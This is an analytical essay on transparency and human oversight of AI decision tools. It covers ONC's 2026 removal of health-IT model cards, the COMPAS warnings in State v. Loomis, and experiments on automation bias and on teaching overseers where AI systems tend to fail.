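ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. The rule drops the model card requirement from 28 December but keeps the privacy and security criteria that ONC had also proposed to remove. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that vendors will no longer have to display the attributes or keep them up to date. Federal certification will also stop covering how vendors monitor "model drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and medical practice change. The $1.55 billion in Pennic's title is the government's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, not just from dropping the model cards. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven.

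### Did anyone open them?

The evidence that nobody read the cards is thin. The proposed rule gives no figure for how often users opened them. The claim that clinicians lack time came from the vendors' trade group, the EHR Association, in an April 2025 letter to the office, when the requirement was less than four months old. The vendors may well be right, but they were not neutral, because they were paying to meet the requirement.

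The office added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a single attribute, or that the cards had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own data. Vendors and hospitals could count clicks on model cards within hospital software, but the public can't. We would therefore expect to find no public evidence after a year whether nobody opened the cards or many people did and no one published the numbers.

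The same proposal gives better evidence for another change. The office also wanted to drop a requirement for software that helps clinicians merge outside medication lists into a patient's record, and argued that this was safe because clinicians already used the feature routinely. It cited vendors' test results for 2024, which showed that customers of Epic, one of the largest vendors, had reconciled 66 million medications, and that clinicians using Oracle's system were rejecting 2.69 million outside medications a month. A similar count of how often staff opened the sepsis model's card would have directly answered the question of whether they read it.

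Savings were also judged early. The original estimate covered ten years and assumed that hospitals would gradually move to better tools. The lack of published benefits after less than one year is only weak evidence against that estimate, though it doesn't support it either.

The vendors' complaint was about clinicians "during care delivery", but HTI-1 was also meant for organisations deciding whether to adopt a tool. The office concluded from the complaint that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to organisations and professionals deciding whether to implement or use a tool. A doctor's failure to open a card at the bedside is not evidence about whether a committee would find it useful when approving software.

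### The case for keeping the cards

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. These teams could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare what the vendor had promised with what the tool did.

This objection is serious, but it changes what we can expect the cards to do. If the safety team reads them instead of the nurse, the nurse learns of a weakness only when the team turns it into a ward rule, a training slide or a warning on the screen. The cards would still matter to oversight indirectly, but their value would depend on that step, which HTI-1 did not require and neither side of the dispute measured.

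In a February 2026 letter on behalf of the California Department of Justice, Bonta responds to each of the office's reasons. He disputes the claim that providers do not use the information, citing his own inquiry, in which hospitals struggled because they could not see into vendors' models. Providers also told him they needed clear and complete information from vendors. He also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The coalition collected more than 150 responses from its members in March 2025, and about 90% of respondents rated transparency as important. Thirty-six health systems were using the coalition's model cards.

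These findings do not show whether staff read the federal cards. Members of a coalition on responsible AI can be expected to call transparency important, and saying so takes less effort than opening a card. The inquiry also began more than two years before HTI-1 took effect, so it may largely describe hospitals that did not yet have the cards. It does provide good evidence that information was not getting from vendors to hospitals, which was the problem HTI-1 was meant to solve.

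Bonta is more persuasive when he argues that if providers have difficulty using the cards, the government should revise them instead of giving them up. Vendors could have cut the 31 attributes down to a page of warnings, or shown the relevant warning when it applied. Either would have been closer to what the Dutch clinicians asked for. Removing the cards does nothing to inform the staff who weren't reading them, and it takes the information away from the safety teams. The office could reply that a redesign would have imposed new costs for a speculative benefit.

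Bonta argues that the office should not lower its standard to match companies it cannot regulate, because so many providers use certified products that certification sets expectations for the whole market. He also points out that the office counted the burden the cards place on vendors but overlooked the burden on hospitals of losing them. Federal anti-discrimination law, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, which will be harder for a hospital that cannot see a tool's inputs. Bonta adds that an executive order does not excuse an agency from justifying its decision.

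The office was not persuaded. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the final rule, the office acknowledged that transparency is valuable but held that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the anti-discrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic objects that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the anti-discrimination rule to cover them. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of the final rule's changes in general terms, but its statement does not mention model cards.

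From 28 December, a hospital that wants the information will have to get it by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. If the vendor refuses, the hospital's staff will have to rely on the vendor's word, as the Californian hospitals did.

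### Warnings that reach the decision-maker

American courts have tried delivering risk assessments more directly to the person making the decision. COMPAS, a commercial tool, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In Wisconsin, its scores appeared in the presentence investigation report, which the judge receives before sentencing the defendant. Eric Loomis, whose judge had referred to his scores, argued that their use violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

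In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges could use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court also ordered that any presentence report containing COMPAS scores carry written warnings. The report must inform the judge that:

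- the company treats its method as proprietary, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors;
- the scores rest on data about groups, and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study validating it for Wisconsin's population;
- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher-risk;
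- its developers made it for decisions by the corrections department, such as those on treatment and supervision, and not for sentencing.

Putting the warnings in the same document as the score solves the delivery problem more thoroughly than HTI-1 did, because the judge has to read that document to do the job and does not have to click on anything. Judges can still start skipping a warning that appears in every report.

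The content is weaker than the delivery. The statement that the tool was not made for sentencing is as clear as anything on a Model Facts label, but the court still allowed judges to use the tool at sentencing. The warning about minority offenders gives no numbers and does not say whether the studies were right. A judge who takes it seriously when sentencing a Black defendant rated high-risk knows that the score may be too high, but not whether it is or by how much. The judge could ignore the score, discount it by an arbitrary amount or use it as before, and the warning gives no basis for choosing among them.

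An outsider would also find it difficult to tell which of them a judge had chosen. The court did not order any measurement of how closely sentences followed the scores before and after the warnings. The written explanation it requires does not show whether the score influenced the sentence, since a judge who was swayed by it can still list other factors that justify the sentence.

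## How often do people catch an AI system's errors?

In an experiment, researchers decide when the AI system is wrong and know the right answer, so they can measure how far people follow its output, which an outsider reading a judge's reasons cannot do. Participants in most of these experiments know that the system can fail but not where it tends to fail, so their results are a baseline for overseers who never received the findings in a risk document.

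Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag.

### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both errors in the 1990s, in research with NASA on highly automated aircraft. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues attribute these errors to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

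Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would also show a real fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, which is a reason to be cautious about overseers' own accounts of why they accepted an output.

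Pilots rarely fly without automation, so these trials could not show how many problems they would have missed on their own. Skitka, in *Automation*, reports an experiment that compared students working with and without an automated aid. Each of the 80 students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

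Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen.

The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An organisation that looked only at this total would conclude that the arrangement worked and miss how much worse people had become at the events where they were the only safeguard.

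The students underestimated how reliable the aid was, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so blind trust does not explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce both kinds of error on 144 students working alone or in pairs. Neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a significant difference to errors of commission or omission. Explaining both kinds of error to students in advance reduced errors of commission from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission. The EU AI Act's clause on awareness of automation bias relies on roughly the same remedy, which may help a caseworker who has a recommendation to check more than a nurse who sees no alert.

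### Doctors with wrong advice

Experiments with doctors mostly measure errors of commission, because the AI offers an answer in every case. The best-known is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

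*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller study in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. The table shows both groups' results by experience.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Harmless scans rated unremarkable without AI | Harmless scans rated unremarkable with a false AI finding |
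|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it is unclear how much it protects people. Highly experienced readers of mammograms still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong, while highly experienced readers in the aneurysm study were unaffected. The aneurysm percentages are based on only 30 readings per group. The mammogram figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing a correct suggestion, which would also happen if the radiologists had no AI.

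The same problem affects a randomised trial with a language model, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older model. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

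That average covers all six cases, but all the doctors received sound advice in three of them. If the whole gap arose in the other three, doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those. The average also includes doctors who never looked at the advice. Consulting it was optional, and only about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. However, the comparison group received good advice, so the trial does not show that doctors with flawed advice did worse than doctors with none.

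Wrong advice can also affect a decision that researchers are not measuring. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a randomised simulation in which radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, received incorrect estimates of breast cancer risk with written cases. The estimates did little harm to the residents' classification of the findings. But in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, the residents chose the next step for the patient according to the wrong estimate, which a test of classification alone would have missed.

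Fluent explanations do not reliably help people catch an AI system's errors, and can make them miss more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Among members of the public, a plain-language explanation from a language model improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors did not show this pattern. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

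### A system that gets steadily worse

In all these experiments, the system's overall reliability stayed the same. Real systems can deteriorate, and an overseer should ideally notice. Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026) summarises a randomised study of this situation, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 13 November 2026). Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to 0%. In the last block, they also mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw.

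The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% at the start to about 58% at the end. At the start, they would have scored about 90% by accepting every AI suggestion, so they were overriding some correct answers. If every suggestion at the end was wrong, they could be right only by overriding the AI. They would then have overridden it in more than half of the cases, and followed it or made some other mistake in about two in five.

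Far fewer of them said that the system had got worse. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. Some physicians must therefore have repeatedly corrected the tool's outputs without reporting that it had deteriorated. In a hospital, such corrections would protect individual patients, but a safety officer who waited for physicians to report a fault would probably hear about it late, if at all.

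The study describes its evidence as initial, and it has clear limits, several of which Neely lists. It tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. But an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a slow one, so this last limit does not make the result more reassuring.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

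Researchers often propose that people form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, a technique called cognitive forcing. They expect someone who has already committed to a judgement to notice a disagreement and look again. One group in the heart-sound study worked this way but did no better overall. In the last block, its accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first.

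This is surprising, because judging first should help most when the AI is always wrong. With only 48 physicians split between the groups, the 13-point gap may be partly chance, so we shouldn't conclude that judging first does harm. Still, the result counts against treating the technique as a proven safeguard.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests one way the technique could fail. Radiology residents rated mammograms, then reassessed them with an AI's output and gave reasons for any change. When they changed the rating, they gave a mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. If an AI's output matches a mistaken first judgement, it could make the person surer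 of that judgement without prompting another look at the image.

### Discriminatory recommendations

In medicine, researchers can usually identify errors by checking against a correct diagnosis. Errors are harder to define when the risk is discrimination, one of the main things the EU AI Act expects overseers to prevent. The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a large experiment on human oversight of this risk, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

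First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of how well they would do a job, and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out both.

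Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the discrimination, even though the professionals had been warned about it. Measuring how much the warning helped would require an experiment that varies what people know, because everyone who used the generic AI in this one was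 warned.

Too much trust in the AI was not the reason, since even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences about applicants, including discriminatory ones. An auditor who counted overrides would have found many, and might have taken them as proof of independent judgement.

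The incentives made the task harder because professionals who rejected the generic hiring model's advice out of concern for fairness could expect to lose money. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic model was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' tests, at 91.3% against 84.5%. These incentives are realistic, since employers also reward results. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers written guidelines on overriding and regular data on their own performance.

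### Ignoring good advice

Other research also finds people relying on AI too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, let some doctors use GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, while others had only their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* attributes such results to doctors sticking to a first impression, and adds that the same habit can lead them to accept a wrong suggestion when it matches what they already believe.

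This complicates attempts to improve oversight by making people more suspicious. A doctor who overrides the system more often will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers. If a system is right 95 times in 100, overriding a tenth of its correct answers would introduce more mistakes than the system makes.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial in real care, found little sign of automation bias. Some doctors received a report from a chatbot before seeing the patient, and the researchers tested whether a statistical classifier could tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors who had no report. The classifier did little better than chance, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the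 researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have caught one, and doctors who ignored the reports would have produced the same result.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

These error rates do not apply directly to a hospital or a benefits office. Gaube and colleagues point out that detecting errors depends on how detectable they are, the overseer's ability and the available interventions, and each experiment sets these conditions differently.

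The systems in the experiments also fail unusually often. Skitka's aid went wrong in 12 of 100 events, the simulated mammography AI in 12 of its last 40 images, and the advice in the Pakistani trial in three of six cases. If overseers miss 60% of a system's errors, 18 errors get through in every 100 cases when the system errs 30 times, but only about one when it errs twice. The harm in practice may be much smaller than the experiments suggest. However, people could miss a larger share of the errors when errors are rare, because someone who almost never sees one has little reason to keep looking. The mix of cases matters too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag an image when their reading list contains more cancers than usual.

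Low stakes probably make participants less careful than they would be at work. Skitka's students were earning course credit, and no patient suffered from a wrong answer about a written case. Other features of laboratory studies can make participants more careful. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, and participants know their decisions are being studied. Neely would not expect a claims assessor who approves an AI's output fifty times a day to do better than the physicians in the heart-sound study. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) observes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis also use fixed written cases. In a consultation, by contrast, the doctor is still gathering information when the advice arrives.

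Sessions lasting an hour or two cannot show how oversight changes over months. Overseers might become bored and check less, or they might learn a system's weak points from experience. This learning may be slow. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Error rates are hard to calculate outside the laboratory because there is no agreed right answer, which also makes it hard for inspectors to prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier use hiring as an example. The provider may have built the system around one interpretation of fairness while the deployer holds another, and the law does not make clear whether the deployer's overseers must adopt the provider's. Views on the right outcome may also change over time. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is, for now, the only workable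 way to prove that automation bias has influenced a decision.

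## Does telling overseers about known weaknesses help?

Some researchers have told people in advance where an AI tends to fail. This can help, though less reliably than one would expect from simple arithmetic. It helps mainly when people can recognise the cases described and do better than the AI on them.

### Oversight as signal detection

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions based on ambiguous evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Intervening on a wrong output is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and intervening on a correct output is a false alarm.

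An overseer's sensitivity is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and their decision threshold is how much evidence they need before they intervene. Suppose one overseer intervenes on 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones, while a colleague intervenes on 98% and 50%. Under signal detection theory's standard assumption of bell-shaped distributions, they have the same sensitivity, but the colleague has a lower threshold. Among 1,000 outputs of which 50 are wrong, the colleague catches 49 errors instead of 42, but also stops 475 correct outputs instead of 152. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains that people who face ambiguous evidence cannot reduce their misses without raising more false alarms.

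The best threshold depends on how often the system is wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how often it occurs with wrong outputs divided by how often it occurs with right ones. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. In the housing benefit example, suppose an applicant's stated income and payslips disagree in 40% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. This mismatch then has a likelihood ratio of 2.

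Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, and assume that correct responses cost nothing. The overseer should intervene if the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, which happens when the likelihood ratio is above this threshold:

best threshold = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The formula is a special case of the equation that Lynn and colleagues give for the expected value of a threshold.

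Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the best threshold is 19 × 0.1, or 1.9, so the payslip mismatch is just strong enough to justify stepping in. If 30% are wrong, the threshold falls to about 0.23. This is below 1, so the overseer should step in even without specific evidence, and hold back only when what they see is more than four times as common among right outputs as among wrong ones. Knowing that errors cluster in one type of case therefore justifies acting on much weaker evidence there.

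### What a documented weakness could be worth

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Thirty of the errors fall in a subgroup of 100 outputs that the model card describes as a weak spot. The overseer has time to check 100 outputs fully and can only glance at the rest. Full checks catch every error in the outputs checked, while glancing catches 20% of the errors in the others.

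| How the overseer uses the 100 full checks | Errors caught by full checks | Errors caught elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 9 of 45 | 14 |
| On the documented subgroup | 30 | 4 of 20 | 34 |
| On the subgroup, but the document is out of date | 5 | 4.5 of 45 | 9.5 |

In the last row, the developer has changed the system since writing the card, and errors now occur evenly across all cases. The overseer trusts the card so much that they give everything else half as much attention and catch only 10% of the errors there, so they do worse than if they had never seen the card.

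If the card is right and the overseer still halves their attention elsewhere, they catch 32 errors. On these figures, using the card is worthwhile if the chance that it is still accurate is above one in five. Using it would be less worthwhile if the subgroup contained fewer of the errors.

The card can also help an overseer who has time to look at every output. Only 20 of the 900 outputs outside the subgroup are wrong, so the best threshold for them is 4.4, compared with 0.23 for outputs inside it. With the first overseer's sensitivity, a person using a single threshold of 1.9 would catch about 38 errors and raise about 89 false alarms. With separate thresholds, the same person would catch about 41 errors and raise about 63 false alarms. A general warning to be careful can't produce this improvement, because it lowers the threshold for every output.

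The calculation also shows that paying less attention outside the subgroup is partly rational, but doing so becomes dangerous when the list of weaknesses is incomplete or out of date.

People may not adjust their thresholds well in practice. Lynn and colleagues report that participants in signal detection tasks do not easily adapt their thresholds when researchers change the payoffs. They also cite findings that people overestimate how often rare events occur. An overseer might therefore know the correct error rate and still apply the wrong threshold.

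### Descriptions shown with the case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings shown on screen alongside the cases they applied to. They hired 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned each person to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. For each job, 25 people worked without AI, 25 had AI suggestions, and 25 had the suggestions plus "behaviour descriptions", which stated how accurate the AI was on a particular kind of case. A typical one was "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

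The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its errors. Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but only two of five in one weak subgroup and one of five in another. The descriptions appeared only on the ten cases in the weak subgroups.

For reviews and birds, people with the descriptions were significantly more accurate overall than people without AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without descriptions. The second comparison matters most for a risk document. For satellite images, the three groups did not differ significantly. People were already about 90% accurate on these without help, and could correct the AI without being told where it failed.

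Descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak subgroups, a pair of similar woodpecker species. People who had only the AI's suggestion did worse on these birds than people without AI. Adding the description removed this disadvantage, since people could see the difference between the species once they had a reason to look for it.

With hotel reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference on the weak subgroups. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know what to do with the information. Yet the AI was wrong on seven of the ten flagged reviews, and since each review was either genuine or fake, always choosing the opposite answer would have been right on those seven. Participants saw the error rate when deciding but did not adopt this rule. An instruction such as "check the payslips by hand" might work better than a percentage, although this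 experiment did not compare the two.

The researchers also noticed that people given descriptions relied more on the AI in the unflagged cases. This improved their results because the AI was nearly always right in those cases, but the same reliance causes the loss in the last row of the invented example. The evidence for this increased reliance is weak, since the significant differences on unflagged cases were again in comparisons with people who had no AI. Each person's 20 unflagged cases also included only one error, so the experiment could show little about how many unexpected errors people miss when they rely more on the AI.

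The participants were not experts and were paid $2 regardless of accuracy. The researchers also told both AI groups that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was 73% accurate on the cases they saw. This does not bias the comparison between the two groups, but real overseers might respond differently to a system whose accuracy matched its description.

### Lessons before the work starts

Training overseers is the other obvious way to tell them about a known weakness. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that finds types of case where people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each type, for example as driving on a clear, quiet highway at night.

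In each lesson, participants answered an example with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a description of that type of case, along with advice on whether to use the AI for it, a comparison of the AI's accuracy with people's, and more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

In one experiment, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. Each condition had 50 participants, who judged 20 images. In another experiment, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Some participants saw an on-screen recommendation to use or ignore the AI in the current case, either in addition to lessons or instead of them.

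| Help available | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| AI and recommendations on the case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| AI and practice without descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |

On its own, the AI scored 79.0% on the traffic lights and 72.9% on the questions. Only the traffic-light lessons produced a significant improvement over using the AI without lessons. People who took them also worked faster, taking about six seconds per image instead of nearly eight.

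Practice without descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy, so familiarity with the task probably does not explain the whole gain. However, the lessons beat this kind of practice by only 2.2 percentage points, which could be chance, and the practice used cases selected by a different algorithm. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the written descriptions added. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to work out the AI's weak areas for themselves. Only half described them correctly, and that half performed significantly better than the rest, which is a reason to include written descriptions.

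The recommendations did not significantly help with either task, which is disappointing for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with alerts, as the Dutch clinicians who asked for active warnings did. On traffic lights, people who received both lessons and recommendations scored lower than people who received only the lessons. On the exam questions, people who received only recommendations took about six seconds longer per question than people with the plain AI and scored five points lower, though the drop in accuracy was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

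These recommendations came from an algorithm's estimate of where people should trust the AI, so alerts about a well-tested weakness could still help even if the recommendations do not. Cabrera and colleagues advise describing only common or serious problems, because people start to ignore messages that appear constantly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds similarly mixed results in the wider literature, where neither training overseers nor showing them the AI's confidence has consistently helped.

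### A second look at the language model result

Lessons helped with traffic lights but not with exam questions. One possible reason, which Mozannar and colleagues point out, is that GPT-3.5 scored about 20 points higher on the questions than people working alone. Knowing that the AI is weak at a subject helps people little if they are even weaker at it. The model's answers also came with explanations and sometimes expressions of uncertainty, which may already have shown people when to doubt them.

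Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, reran the exam-question study with a different measure. Participants said whether they would use the AI for each question, but did not have to answer it. Twenty people did this before and after reading the descriptions from the original study. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

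This shows that people can learn from the descriptions in ways that team accuracy does not reveal. But the study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, after finding that most of the online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously.

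The gains were also uneven, as accuracy at predicting the AI's failures rose for ten categories of question but fell for four. For moral scenarios, it dropped from 64% to 12%. Stringham and colleagues found that participants had apparently matched questions in these four categories to descriptions that did not clearly apply. An overseer who misapplies a warning this way will check the wrong cases or trust the AI when they should not. The warnings on the Model Facts label avoid much of this problem because a doctor can look up whether they apply.

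The descriptions may be partly to blame. When Stringham and colleagues tested the original method on known weaknesses, its descriptions scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for how closely they matched those weaknesses. Simply giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common produced descriptions that scored close to 4 in several tests.

They also propose two measures of whether a weakness is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones. The subgroup in the invented example has a coverage of 60% and an error ratio of 30/70, or 0.43. The best decision threshold is the ratio of the two costs divided by the error ratio, here 0.1/0.43, which gives 0.23 again. Because the threshold depends on the costs, no single cut-off suits every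 use. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5 but accept that groups with a lower ratio could deserve attention in medicine.

Real weaknesses may account for fewer errors than the one in the invented example. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five skills above the 0.5 cut-off, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. One warning is easier to remember than five, but it prevents fewer mistakes. If a documented group of 18 outputs contained only 6 of the 50 errors in the invented example, checking that group first would raise the total caught from 14 to about 18, instead of to 34.

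### Which weaknesses people can learn from experience

Overseers who aren't told about a system's weaknesses might still discover them by using it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with a game about a factory line. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective, and players could accept its verdict or have the right answer computed. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing the answer neither earned nor lost money. The researchers hired 25 online workers for each condition and told them the results of their choices but not the pattern behind Marvin's errors.

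Players gradually learned simple patterns. One player, whose Marvin failed on all small circles, first learned to distrust small red circles, then found that Marvin also failed on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to realise that colour did not matter. A sentence in a model card could have given this player the rule at the start. Players did worse when the pattern had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and generally when the objects had more features.

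Players found it harder to learn where Marvin failed when it also made errors on other types of object. They still improved with time when Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of one type and never on others, but when it failed on 85% of that type and 15% of everything else, the share who chose correctly stayed close to half. The incentives may be partly responsible, because accepting Marvin's verdict on the other objects earned only 1 cent more on average than computing the answer.

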